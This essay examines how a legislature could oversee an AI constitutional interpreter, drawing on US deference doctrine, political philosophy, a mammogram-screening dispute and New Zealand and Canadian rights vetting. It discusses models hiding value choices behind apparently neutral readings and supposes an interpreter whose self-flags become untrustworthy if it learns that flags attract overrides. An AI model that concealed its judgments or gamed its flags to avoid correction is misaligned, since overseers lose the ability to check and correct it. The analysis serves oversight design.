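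| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

Agencies won 57% of these cases. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013. But Justice Department figures put the government's success rate since 2024 at about 60%, similar to before, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Lisandra Ortiz Quoted on Skidmore Deference in Law360*. *Deference Realities* (2026), which covers about 500,000 cases, warns that win rates are hard to read as effects of deference law, for many reasons. For example, agencies may write safer rules when they expect stricter judges, and challengers may bring weaker cases.

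The differences between the rows matter more here than the total. Agencies won 16 of 18 cases when the court found that the statute left them a choice, and 4 of 19 when it found the statute clear. Goodwin and Holm list terms, such as "crime of child abuse", that courts could arguably have treated as leaving a choice but did not. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a judge who has already decided against the agency has reason to call the statute clear, but in both situations whoever sorts the case has largely decided it.

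Giving weight to the expert's opinion seems to have mattered much less. Judges used some part of the *Skidmore* test for weighing an agency's opinion in 15 of the 49 cases where they chose the best reading themselves. Agencies won 53% of those 15, compared with 55% of all 49. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that appeals courts disagree about how much weight the test gives agencies.

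A stronger form of deference survives in criminal sentencing. Under a 1993 decision, judges must follow the US Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines unless the commentary is unlawful, inconsistent with the guideline or plainly wrong. Reason's *A new Supreme Court case tests the limits of judicial deference* (2026) describes the challenge to this rule in *Beaird v. United States*. The guidelines allow a longer sentence when a gun can take a "large capacity" magazine, but only the commentary defines that as more than 15 rounds. Legal skill can't show that 15 is a better number than 12 or 20, but someone has to pick one. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that at the argument in October 2026 the justices seemed sceptical of ending the deference, and some worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences. A legislature that reopened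 settled readings would face a similar problem.

### Legal skill on the other side

In all these cases the reviewing judges knew more about reading statutes than the agencies did, though the agencies knew more about squirrels or emissions. Roberts gave the judges' legal skill as one reason for leaving legal meaning to them. An AI interpreter has more legal skill than the legislature reviewing it, while the legislature has the link to voters that Kagan valued in agencies.

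If competence decides who should have the last word, Roberts's argument now favours the interpreter on whether a text has been misread. Kagan's argument about accountability favours the legislature on value choices. When people no longer want the text, both justices would leave any change to elected lawmakers. So the two opinions, though they disagreed about agencies, would lead a legislature to much the same practice of deferring on meaning and deciding on policy.

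That conclusion has limits, because competence was only one of Roberts's reasons. He relied mainly on a 1946 statute that tells the reviewing court to decide questions of law, and on judges' constitutional role. Similarly, an override clause gives the legislature the last word whether or not its members are good at law. Members keep that power even if the competence argument is right, though the argument bears on how they should use it.

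*Loper Bright* also leaves little room for value choices inside a text, because it assumes a best reading in every case. The tax lawyer John Townsend, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Townsend on Loper Bright Flip Flops on Chevron Deference* (2026), describes *Chevron* as a tie-breaker for cases in which judges could not work out which reading was best. His account suggests that a question is a value choice if a competent reader has tried every tool and still cannot rank the remaining readings. Even on Roberts's view, a charter that allows "reasonable" limits leaves someone a choice. The charter does not specify who, but an override clause is a good reason to think it is the legislature.

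*Skidmore*'s test for how much weight to give an expert carries over only in part. Members could check whether a ruling is consistent with the interpreter's earlier ones without being great lawyers. But they should be wary of relying on a ruling's persuasiveness, because a very able system can argue persuasively for a wrong result. McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, object to giving agencies extra weight for expertise in interpretation, because this would give the government an advantage in court that no private party has. The objection is weaker here because an interpreter is not a party to the cases it decides. It would be stronger if the interpreter favoured the government, as some models seem to.

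### Expertise and the right to decide

The best-known case for a political last word on rights is Jeremy Waldron's essay *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). Waldron, a legal philosopher, assumes a society with working democratic institutions and courts, where most people take rights seriously but disagree about what they require. He finds that neither courts nor legislatures clearly reach better answers. Judges spend much of their effort on texts and precedents, while legislators can argue about the moral question directly. He contrasts the House of Commons debates on abortion in the 1960s with the American decision in *Roe v. Wade*. He then argues that only legislators can tell a citizen who loses that her vote counted as much as anyone else's, although judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote.

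An AI interpreter weakens the first half of this argument, the comparison of answers, more than the second, the citizen's equal vote. If the AI really is the better lawyer, it gives better answers than legislators do about whether a law has been misread. There is still no neutral way to score answers on value choices, so the equal vote still matters there. But Waldron's case also relies on legislators debating the question. If members reverse a ruling they have not understood, the losing citizen gets an equal vote but nothing else that Waldron valued.

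The philosopher David Estlund gives a more general reason for separating skill from power in *Democratic Authority* (2008). The expert/boss fallacy, as he calls it, is to infer that people must obey someone because that person knows better. A dietitian may be right about what you should eat without having any right to make you eat it. Estlund thinks political authority must rest on grounds that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts on justice are.

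However, Estlund holds that a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to do better than a random choice. Legislators who reverse an interpretation without informing themselves do no better than drawing lots. His argument therefore supports giving them the power to override, but it does not justify using it without understanding the issue.

Joseph Raz's account of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), leans the other way. For Raz, one person has authority over another when the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directions than by deciding alone. The directions then replace the follower's own weighing of those reasons. A walker who hires a mountain guide and argues about every turn gets little benefit from the guide.

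Under Raz's test, members should defer to the interpreter on whether the charter has been misread if the interpreter reads it better than they do and they have good reason to follow it. The test applies subject by subject, so it does not automatically extend to value choices. Raz also accepted in later work that on some matters deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, and many people would include the basic terms of their political life among those matters.

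Raz's theory allows people to correct an authority without redoing its work, because a mistake can be clear without being large. His example is a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is plainly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is off by thousands may look normal until someone adds the numbers again. Similarly, legislators could safely override a ruling that relies on a repealed clause, but finding a subtle flaw in a hundred pages of reasoning would take the kind of checking that courts attempt with technical evidence.

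Raz and Estlund answer different questions, so a legislature can follow both. It can keep the right to override any ruling, as Estlund's argument allows, and have good reason not to use it against most alleged misreadings. Some lawyers would object even to that much deference. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI could have the legitimacy of human law even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. If it could not, a sound ruling that stands only because members let a deadline pass would lack some of that legitimacy, and a vote to accept the ruling would supply part of what is missing.

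### Who does the sorting

All of this assumes that someone can see where the interpreter made a value choice. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, by Coan and Surden, argues that AI can hide such choices but cannot remove them, a principle it calls the "law of conservation of judgment". When people give a constitutional question to an AI system, the moral and political judgment moves to another stage, such as choosing the system, wording the question or telling the system which method of interpretation to use.

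Coan and Surden tested the idea in 2024 on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using the questions from two recent US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. When given no method, both models upheld the existing precedents. When told to follow the original public meaning of the Constitution, roughly what its words meant to people when they were adopted, both models overruled the precedents. When given a longer description of the same method, which stressed how uncertain original meaning can be, both models upheld the abortion precedent again. The models also reversed themselves all eight times that Coan and Surden gave them standard counterarguments.

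Those models are old, and current ones may hold their position better against counterarguments. But their answers will probably still depend on the interpretive method they are told to use, because the method is part of the question. Many of an interpreter's value choices may therefore be made in its instructions. Whoever told it to follow original meaning, or gave it no method, has influenced hundreds of future cases. A legislature that reviews rulings one at a time and never reads the instructions could miss those choices.

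An obvious objection to sorting as a remedy is that it also takes legal skill. To call something a value choice, a member has to know that no legal argument settles it, and the interpreter is better placed to know that than anyone else. Coan and Surden's own example, in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), shows the difficulty. They describe asking two AI systems whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent, also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Coan and Surden regard neither answer as simply wrong, since each system made a different choice about how to read the text, but many lawyers would say that Claude misread the word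 "soldier".

The interpreter may also mislabel a disagreement without anyone noticing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how language models settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. The answer can then look neutral or inevitable, although it rests on the model's own criteria. An interpreter that did this would present its value choices as the only possible reading, and legislators who accepted its labels would be deferring on values while believing that they were deferring on law. If legislators did the labelling themselves, they would be tempted to call every unwelcome ruling a value choice.

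Members can reduce both risks without becoming better lawyers than the interpreter:

- They can turn Coan and Surden's experiment into a sorting test. A separate copy of the interpreter decides the case under several recognised methods of interpretation. If the result stays the same under all of them, the text probably settles the question. If it changes, the choice of method is doing the work. The copy should also answer some questions with obvious answers, in case it changes its mind about everything.
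- They can ask human lawyers from different schools of thought whether the point is open. AI systems are a poor substitute here, because they tend to agree with one another where lawyers split.
- They can require the interpreter to mark the steps at which another reading was defensible. Coan and Surden recommend asking a model to list its value, policy and legal assumptions. They found that models do this fairly well, even though the list may not describe how the model reached its answer.

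Someone still has to decide which methods count as recognised, so the judgment has moved again. But elected members can understand and publicly debate whether a charter should mean what its drafters thought it meant or what its words have come to mean. It is better to make the judgment in that debate than deep inside a long legal opinion.

When a step remains doubtful, members can misclassify it in two ways. If they take a value choice for a point of law, a policy that nobody voted for stays in force. If they take a point of law for a value choice, they reverse a sound reading while believing that they have only weighed things differently. The second mistake worries lawyers more, but it happens in public and a later vote can undo it, whereas the first may never be noticed.

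### Congress and the breast-screening advice

A dispute about medical advice shows how hard it can be to classify an override, even in hindsight. In November 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts in prevention and primary care, changed its advice on mammograms. Since 2002 it had recommended one every one or two years for women aged 40 and over. It now recommended one every two years for women aged 50 to 74 and advised against routine screening for women in their forties, saying they should decide individually.

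The evidence review behind the panel's advice found that screening cut deaths from breast cancer by about 15% in women aged 39 to 49 and about 14% in women in their fifties. But fewer younger women develop the disease, so doctors would have to invite about 1,900 of them for screening to prevent one death, compared with about 1,300 women in their fifties. Younger women also had more false alarms. After weighing these harms, the panel judged that the net benefit for younger women was small.

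The Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in March 2010, made most private insurers cover, free of charge, any preventive service that the panel rated A or B. The panel now gave screening for women in their forties a C, so Congress wrote an exception into the Act. The exception required insurers to treat the panel's last advice on breast screening before November 2009 as current, so the 2002 recommendation applied.

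Congress gave no reason in the exception, which fits each kind of objection. Some critics pointed out that the panel had no oncologists, which suggests that they thought it had misjudged the evidence. Others accepted the figures but weighed them differently, thinking that one saved life was worth more false alarms than the panel allowed. Some mainly feared that insurers would stop paying. They objected to a rule that Congress itself was making, which tied free cover to the panel's ratings. Requiring insurers to cover mammograms from age 40 would have met that objection without setting aside anyone's medical advice.

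The disagreement over weighing seems the most likely explanation, since the numbers were public and Congress offered none of its own. If so, the panel's greater skill with evidence was not a strong reason to defer.

The panel kept its C rating for women in their forties in 2016, and Congress passed further laws to keep the 2002 advice in force. In 2024 the panel instead recommended screening every two years from 40 to 74. It relied partly on rising rates of breast cancer among women in their forties and on new modelling, which estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women screened.

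The panel's change of advice does not show that Congress had been right all along. The panel changed its advice partly because the facts had changed, and data from the 2010s cannot show that it misread the evidence in 2009. If Congress disagreed with the panel about how to weigh harms and benefits, nothing the panel learned later could prove either side right.

Congress had an easier task in this case than a legislature overriding an AI interpreter would. The panel gave medical advice and did not interpret a founding text. Members could also turn to rival experts, because the American Cancer Society still recommended yearly mammograms from 40. A legislature facing an interpreter better than every available lawyer would have no such second opinion. Congress never recorded which objection it was acting on, so nobody can now say whether the exception corrected a mistake or made one. To learn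 from its overrides, a legislature would have to record the kind of objection when it votes.

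## Choosing which rulings to examine: lessons from Attorney-General vetting

Members cannot sort their objections to a ruling that nobody has read. A human supreme court decides perhaps fifty to a hundred cases a year, and journalists and lawyers pick out the important ones. An AI interpreter could decide thousands, because each ruling would cost very little. Most would concern matters such as a school's uniform rules or the conditions on a fishing licence. Members would need a *flagger*, a person or system that picks out the few rulings worth their time.

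No legislature has had to flag an AI's rulings, but in New Zealand and Canada the Attorney-General, the government's senior law officer, must examine (or *vet*) bills for consistency with protected rights and warn Parliament about those that fail. The record of Attorneys-General can help show what leads officials to flag too much or too little, and how legislators respond to flags. It is no guide to how easy it is to spot a bad ruling, because Attorneys-General flag bills, not rulings.

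### How accurate a flagger has to be

Suppose the interpreter issues 10,000 rulings a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Members and their staff have time to examine 100 properly. If they chose those at random, one of them would be wrong on average.

A flagger that catches half of the wrong rulings and mistakenly flags 5% of the 9,900 right ones would send members 545 rulings, of which 495 are right and only 50 are wrong. Members have time to read fewer than a fifth of these, and a random 100 would include about nine wrong rulings. If the flagger still caught half of the wrong rulings but mistakenly flagged only 0.5% of the right ones, members would receive about 100, half of them wrong, and could read them all.

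Catching more errors would help less than one might expect. A flagger that caught all 100 wrong rulings but still flagged 5% of the right ones would send members 595 rulings. The 100 they had time to examine would include about 17 wrong ones.

| Flagger | Rulings flagged | Wrong rulings among the 100 read | Wrong rulings corrected | Right rulings spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; members read at random | – | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
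| Catches 50%, flags 5% of right rulings | 545 | 9 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Catches 100%, flags 5% of right rulings | 595 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Catches 50%, flags 0.5% of right rulings | about 100 | 50 | 30 | 1 |

The last two columns assume the useful reviewers described at the start, who override 60% of the wrong rulings they read and 2% of the right ones. These reviewers do more good than harm only if more than about 3% of the rulings they read are wrong. Rulings picked at random are wrong less often than that, so reviewing them does more harm than good.

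The table probably makes flagging look better than it is. A flagged ruling looks wrong to somebody even when it is sound, so members might override far more than 2% of the sound rulings that are flagged. With 545 flags, the benefit disappears once members override about 6% of the sound rulings they read, but with 100 flags they could override half of them and there would still be a benefit.

With either of the flaggers that catch half the wrong rulings, members would never see the other fifty each year. An unflagged ruling would still have about a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, compared with 1 in 100 for any ruling before flagging. If members read only flagged rulings, they can't catch a larger share of the wrong ones than the flagger does.

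A flagger can also rank rulings instead of sorting them into two piles, so that members can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. The ranking should reflect both the stakes and the chance of error. A ruling that affects 100,000 people and has a 5% chance of being wrong deserves attention before one that affects 50 people and has a 30% chance.

### New Zealand: many reports, few changes

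Section 7 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 requires the Attorney-General to tell the House of Representatives about any provision in a bill that "appears to be inconsistent" with the rights in the Act. This notice, called a *section 7 report*, is due on the day a government bill is introduced, or as soon as practicable after the introduction of any other bill.

Civil servants do most of the vetting. The Ministry of Justice vets all bills except appropriation bills, which authorise spending, and its own bills, which go to the Crown Law Office. In *The Attorney-General's Reporting Function under Section 7*, a 2005 briefing for a new Attorney-General, the Ministry wrote that a department had to submit the final version of its bill at least two weeks before the relevant cabinet committee met. The lawyers vetting it had to give their advice at least one week before the meeting, so they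 might have only a week to do it.

The lawyers advised that a bill raised no issue, limited a right with justification, or limited a right without justification. They drafted a report for the Attorney-General to sign only in the third case. Since 2003 officials have also published most of their other advice, so that members can see why a bill did not get a report.

By late May 2026, the Ministry of Justice's list of section 7 reports had 105 entries going back to 1991, or about three a year. One entry covers two reports on the same bill. Government bills account for 53 entries, so Attorneys-General have reported on their own colleagues' bills about as often as on all other bills.

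A report does not bind Parliament, and legislators have usually gone ahead with the bill anyway. Janet Hiebert (2005), in *Rights-Vetting in New Zealand and Canada*, examined how Parliament responded to the early reports, bill by bill. The clearest success was a 2001 bill that would have banned the publication of opinion polls for 28 days before an election. The Attorney-General reported that the ban breached freedom of expression. The select committee agreed that the ban had too little justification, and Parliament dropped it.

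A 2002 bill against street racing let the police impound cars they suspected had been raced. The Attorney-General objected that this was an unreasonable seizure, because taking one car would not stop the driver from using another and an owner who had lent the car could not appeal. The committee rejected the main objection and kept the power to impound, but it restored owners' right of appeal. It also pointed out that earlier transport measures with adverse reports, such as random testing of drivers, had become an accepted part of policing. The committee was thus using Parliament's past decisions to ignore reports as a reason to ignore another one.

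Other reports changed nothing. In 2003 the Attorney-General advised that a plan to supervise child sex offenders after their sentences would punish people twice for one offence. The committee replied that supervision was rehabilitation, not punishment. A 2004 bill on support for families left out same-sex couples. The Attorney-General thought a simple drafting change could fix this, but the government took the bill through all its stages in two days without sending it to a committee.

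Ten government bills drew reports between late 2001 and 2004. Hiebert records a change that addressed the report for only one of them, the street-racing bill, though one committee was still at work when she wrote. Since 2014, according to the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *Submission to the CAT in relation to NZ's 6th periodic review*, Parliament's rules have sent every section 7 report to a select committee. This means a committee considers each report, but the rule gives members no reason to agree with it.

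The Electoral Amendment Bill of 2025 was a recent, high-stakes test of Attorney-General vetting. It moved the enrolment deadline from election day to 13 days before, and banned all prisoners from voting. Attorney-General Judith Collins, a senior member of the government that proposed the bill, reported that both changes were inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act. She estimated that the enrolment deadline could directly or indirectly disenfranchise 100,000 people or more, and listed milder options, such as a deadline three, five or seven days before the vote (RNZ, *Christopher Luxon defends voting changes after Judith Collins raises problems*, 2025). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon replied that she had a statutory duty to review bills, and that two weeks was not an unreasonable request.

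The select committee received 2,738 submissions. About 80% of submitters opposed the bill and 0.5% supported it, according to RNZ's *Justice Committee recommends passing Electoral Amendment Bill with some amendments* (2025). The committee kept the deadline and the ban, but changed the ban so that people serving less than three years would lose the vote only if they offended after the law took effect. This met one of Collins's narrower objections, since she had also found the ban inconsistent with the right to the lesser penalty when the law changes after an offence, as the student magazine Salient noted. The bill passed its third reading on 16 December 2025, and most of it was in force by 20 December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Electoral law changes*.

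Both committees kept the policy and corrected an unfair detail. A majority could accept the corrections to the appeal right and the start date without giving up what it wanted. Accepting a report that a policy is unjustified as a whole would require the majority to give up much more, and such reports usually fail.

### Canada: a standard that has produced no reports

New Zealand borrowed the idea from Canada, whose 1960 Bill of Rights already required such reports from the Minister of Justice, who is also the Attorney General. Section 4.1 of the Department of Justice Act now requires the Minister to check every government bill for provisions inconsistent with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and to report any inconsistency to the House of Commons.

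No Minister had reported one by 2005, when Hiebert wrote, or by 2018, and there seems to have been no report since.

The *credible-argument standard* explains much of this. The Minister reports a bill only if lawyers could not make a good-faith argument for it in court with some prospect of success. Parliament did not write this rule into the Act. According to Hiebert, it grew out of practice and is broad enough to let through bills that are in serious tension with protected rights.

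Edgar Schmidt, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, sued the government over the standard in 2012. He said the department's lawyers advised against a report as long as some argument supported the bill, even if that argument had no more than a 5% chance of success. He wanted the Minister to report any bill that was more likely than not to breach the Charter. In *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against him. The judges reasoned that Charter law is often unsettled and that the Minister has limited time. They also saw the report as one of several safeguards, since members can debate whether a bill is constitutional and courts can strike it down later.

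That last reason does not apply to an AI interpreter. Canada can tolerate a lax flagger because courts review the laws it misses. If the interpreter is the final court, the legislature's review is the last check, so any ruling the flagger misses goes unreviewed.

The standard would also work poorly for flagging rulings. A flagger that reported a ruling only when no credible argument supported it would report almost none, because a very capable interpreter can find a credible argument for nearly any result. Flagging every ruling that has a credible argument against it would give members too many hard cases to review. New Zealand's test, whether a provision *appears* inconsistent after someone has examined the justification, is closer to what a legislature needs because the flagger must judge which side is right.

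Vetting can affect Canadian bills without producing a report. Hiebert describes how the Department of Justice examines proposals early and is cabinet's only source of Charter advice. Ministers have come to treat a bill that would need a report as unacceptable, so they change or abandon it first. One reason is that Canadian courts can strike a law down, and a government that had admitted the law was inconsistent with the Charter would find it very hard to defend. New Zealand's courts cannot strike laws down, so a report there does a government less harm.

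A drawback of early advice of this kind is that the public never sees the disagreement. When Canada set up a national DNA data bank, the opposition wanted the police to take samples on arrest. The government refused, saying judges would probably reject this, and allowed samples only after conviction for serious offences. Some members thought the government's lawyers exaggerated such risks. Something similar could happen if ministers asked an AI interpreter privately what it would allow and drafted their bills to fit. There would then be no ruling to flag, and the AI's reading would shape the law without any chance of an override.

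Parliament had little information for judging whether a bill complied with the Charter. When outside groups told committees that a bill breached it, the committees asked to see the government's legal advice and did not get it. Since 2019 the Minister has also had to table a Charter Statement for each government bill, setting out how it might affect Charter rights. The statement gives members some information, but it is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

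Elmer Driedger, a former Deputy Minister of Justice, had expected reports to matter far more. Hiebert quotes his 1977 argument that no government could "politically afford" to have its Minister of Justice resign over a bill or report against it in the House. This has not held in New Zealand, where governments have gone ahead with many bills after an adverse report. Canadian cabinets have behaved roughly as he predicted, but under the credible-argument standard they rarely, if ever, face the choice he had in mind.

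### Too many reports or too few

New Zealand lawyers have criticised section 7 reporting from both directions. Grant Huscroft, whose views Hiebert sets out, thinks Attorneys-General report too often. On his account, a report is perhaps the strongest claim anyone can make against a bill, because it means the bill cannot be justified in a free and democratic society. An Attorney-General who makes that claim should be ready to resign if the government ignores it. When reports are common and nobody resigns, members learn not to take them seriously.

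The early record fits his account. Eight government bills drew reports in the decade to 2001, and Parliament dropped the offending provision from two. Ten more drew reports in about the next three years, and only one was changed in response. These numbers are too small to prove that members had grown tired of reports. Half of the later ten also concerned the same defect, the unequal treatment of unmarried or same-sex couples, which the government planned to fix with a single law and largely did in 2005.

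Huscroft also thinks that some reports were simply wrong. The Attorney-General reported that a 1993 bill breached freedom of expression by requiring people to tell the authorities about suspected child abuse, and a committee had the requirement removed. If Huscroft is right that the duty was justified, members acted on a false alarm. The President of the Law Commission, the state's law reform body, also disputed a 1991 report against random breath tests for drivers.

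Carolyn Archer made the opposite complaint. Her example was a 1999 bill that increased the penalty for murder during a home invasion and applied the increase to past crimes. The Attorney-General did not report on it. Archer argued that a safeguard officials fail to use properly may be worse than none.

Both complaints can be right, because a flagger can miss serious breaches and also raise false alarms, as one with a 50% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate does. Reporting more often would address Archer's complaint but make Huscroft's problem worse, and reporting less often would do the reverse. Satisfying both would require better judgment about each bill.

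Some of the disagreement is about what a report is for. Geoffrey Palmer, the politician who brought section 7 to New Zealand, held that reporting is a question of law, not political judgment. Hiebert argues instead that whether a limit on a right is "reasonable" depends partly on values, and that reports written mainly by lawyers leave members to accept or reject a legal opinion without debating whether the policy justifies the limit. She wants New Zealand's Attorney-General to acknowledge these value judgments more openly. In Canada, she wants the Minister of Justice to tell Parliament about any bill that carries a substantial Charter risk, and to explain what harm the bill addresses, how seriously it affects the right and why the government did not choose a milder measure. Whoever flags a ruling should similarly say whether they suspect a misreading of the law or a contestable choice of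 values.

Recent court decisions give a rough way to check New Zealand's vetting. The High Court can now declare a law inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act. The law stays in force, but the Attorney-General must report the declaration to Parliament and the government must respond. In 2024 the Attorney-General reported that a bill on gangs breached the freedoms of expression, assembly and association. Its best-known measure banned gang members from wearing their insignia, or patches, in public. The court has since also found the ban inconsistent with the Act, according to the Otago Daily Times' *High Court finds gang patch ban inconsistent with Bill of Rights*.

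Vetting appears to have missed an inconsistency in a 2025 law on equal pay. The law made it harder to claim that employers underpay a job because mostly women do it, and it cancelled 33 claims already under way. The Acting Attorney-General had concluded that the bill appeared consistent with the Bill of Rights Act, a minister's office told RNZ (2025), so members had no warning. *Changes to equal pay rules 'inconsistent' with Bill of Rights* (Tilo, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Justice Paul Radich declared the amended law inconsistent with the right to be free from sex discrimination. A union delegate put the number of workers covered by the cancelled claims at 180,000. The Crown may appeal, so a higher court could still agree with the Acting Attorney-General.

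Radich relied on government documents that, in his view, showed the main motive was to save money. He found "nothing tangible" to support the claim that the old system was not working. Lawyers who vet a bill quickly, and mostly from its text and the sponsoring department's explanation, would struggle to discover this. A flagger of rulings would have the same trouble if it saw only the interpreter's opinion. It would also need the parties' evidence and arguments, because an opinion that misstates the facts can still be internally consistent.

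An AI interpreter would also make scoring harder. In New Zealand, the Attorney-General's view can be compared with a court's, but if the interpreter is the court, no higher legal authority exists to show which unflagged rulings were wrong.

### Flaggers with something to lose

The Attorney-General has to judge the bills of a government in which he or she is a minister. No Right Turn (2023), an anonymous New Zealand political blog and therefore a weak source, described a case that year in which the Attorney-General reported against a government bill but said that he disagreed and that a court decision had forced him to make the report. The government was passing the bill under urgency, a procedure that skips select committees, so the report got none of the usual scrutiny. The blog called this an inherent conflict of interest.

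The conflict has not stopped Attorneys-General from reporting. Half of all reports concern government bills, and an opposition MP said he had never seen a report so "bluntly vicious and damning" as Collins's on the electoral bill (RNZ, 2025). Having officials write the first draft probably helps, and so does publishing their advice, because a minister who rejected it would have to do so in public. The conflict may matter more in close cases, where a minister can honestly adopt whichever view is convenient. The equal pay clearance may be an example, but nothing published so far shows why the Acting Attorney-General reached that conclusion.

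A government would have an even more direct interest in flagging rulings, because it would be a party to many of the cases. It would want to flag the rulings it lost and have little reason to mention the ones it won.

Legislators have a similar bias, which limits how far the New Zealand evidence applies here. A section 7 report is unwelcome to the majority because it stands in the way of a bill they support, and they usually ignore it. A flag on a ruling that upheld one of their laws would also be unwelcome, and they would probably ignore it too, which would result in rubber-stamp deference. But they would welcome a flag on a ruling that struck down one of their laws, and might override the ruling without checking whether the flag was right, so the flag could encourage uninformed reversal.

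If the interpreter were biased towards governments, as some models seem to be, many of its mistakes would be in rulings that upheld laws. A legislature could reserve some of its 100 places for such rulings, and let a minority of members, say a fifth, choose some of these. An opposition party has the strongest motive to find wrong rulings that favoured the government.

### Who should flag an interpreter's rulings

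No single flagger looks good enough by itself, and each would probably miss different things.

The interpreter could flag its own rulings by marking how sure it was at each step. This takes little extra work and covers all 10,000 rulings. But it will not flag mistakes it is confident about, and those are the errors members most need to hear about. Its flags would become even less trustworthy if it learned that flagged rulings attracted overrides, or if its developers trained it to be overridden less often.

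No human office could read every ruling, so a second AI system would probably have to do the first pass and rank the rulings by their chance of error. That system should come from a different developer than the interpreter, because models tend to agree with one another where human lawyers disagree.

The people who lost the case know it well and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. An example from New Zealand shows what outsiders can add. In 2002 several human rights experts told a select committee that a climate change bill gave officials overly broad powers of entry and search. The Attorney-General had not reported on the bill and would not show the committee her legal advice. The committee complained that this left it in an impossible position, but a majority still proposed changes, such as requiring reasonable notice and search warrants and limiting visits to business hours. Parliament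 adopted most of them. Hiebert calls these the most significant rights-based amendments of the period.

Complaints from losing parties would be a poor way to choose rulings on their own, because almost all losers think the ruling was wrong. If every case had one loser and 30% of losers complained, members would receive 3,000 complaints a year. Complaints work better as one input to a ranking. Those that name a particular clause or precedent are easier for others to test than general protests, but poorer litigants would need free help to write them, or the ranking would favour those who could pay.

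An officer appointed by the legislature, with support from more than one party, could combine these sources and decide which rulings to examine first. The officer should be independent of the government and of the company that supplies the interpreter. The job would be mostly the same as the Attorney-General's, but without a seat in cabinet. In New Zealand, a different office vets the Ministry of Justice's own bills, which follows the same principle on a small scale.

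The officer should group rulings before ranking them. An interpreter that applies the same reading everywhere will repeat its mistakes, so 100 wrong rulings a year might come from ten misreadings. If so, members could look at one good example of each and have time left over. Grouping also avoids the weariness Huscroft warned about. New Zealand's Parliament received separate reports on pensions, income tax, residential care and family support, all of which raised the same question about couples. One report on that question might have served members better.

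The officer also has to be able to flag a ruling long after it is issued. In New Zealand, vetting covers a bill as the government introduces it, and the Ministry's 2005 briefing noted that no formal process covered later amendments. Parliament's Standing Orders Committee had turned down a proposal to fill the gap because of the delay and cost. A ruling's effect can also change later, even though its wording stays the same. Suppose the interpreter decides, in a case about one courier, that "correspondence" covers the record of a parcel delivery, and nobody notices. Two years later it relies on that decision to strike down the call-records law. If the officer considers each ruling only once, on the day it appears, the flag comes at the second ruling, after hundreds of people have arranged their affairs around the first.

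Some flags will come too late or reach members who have no time for them. In New Zealand, the reports that changed a bill did so through a committee that could hear evidence and propose different wording. Reports had little chance of changing a bill that the government rushed through. The legislature's rules could stop the 90-day clock in the call-records case whenever the officer flags a ruling, until a committee has reported on it. The losing law or the winning party would then have to wait after each flag, which is another reason to keep false alarms near 0.5%.

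## Checking reasoning the legislature could not have produced

Once the officer has flagged the call-records ruling, a committee has to find out whether it is sound. The committee may be able to check the opinion even though none of its members could have written it. For example, finding the one old telegraph case that bears on call records may take great skill, but a clerk can confirm in minutes that the case exists and contains the sentence the interpreter quoted.

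This advantage shrinks when a mistake could be anywhere in a long argument. If one step in a 200-step opinion is wrong, a member who examines 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of reaching it, and might still miss the mistake. Even if each step had only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, about 18% of such opinions would contain at least one mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which concerns long solutions with marked errors, notes that even experts often struggle to verify what an AI system has written in their field.

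### Leaded petrol and nuclear waste

American judges met this problem in the 1970s, when new environmental laws brought chemistry and nuclear engineering into court. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. People also took in lead from food, water and paint, so it was hard to tell how much harm car exhaust caused. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the rule in January 1975. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the judges thought the statute required the agency to show that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard, and that it had not done so.

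The full court restored the rule in 1976. Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both joined the majority opinion (Justia), but each wrote separately about how judges should review science. In a lecture published by the D.C. Bar, the speaker called their exchange the debate of the decade.

Bazelon thought that judges without technical training could not reliably test scientific evidence. He wanted them instead to make sure that the agency had heard opposing views, explained its reasoning and exposed it to criticism from scientists and the public. Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough about the subject to tell whether the agency had acted rationally, though they did not have to settle the science. He considered review without any understanding a charade, and worse than no review because it would give the decision unearned approval. He had suggested in a 1974 article that appeals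 courts hire scientific aides.

The committee could follow either judge. Under Bazelon's approach, it would confirm that the interpreter heard both sides, published its reasoning and gave outside lawyers time to challenge it. Under Leventhal's approach, members might spend a week learning privacy law before reading the ruling. Bazelon's approach is easier for members, but a good procedure can still produce a wrong ruling. Leventhal's approach requires them to close part of the capability gap, which gets harder as the interpreter improves.

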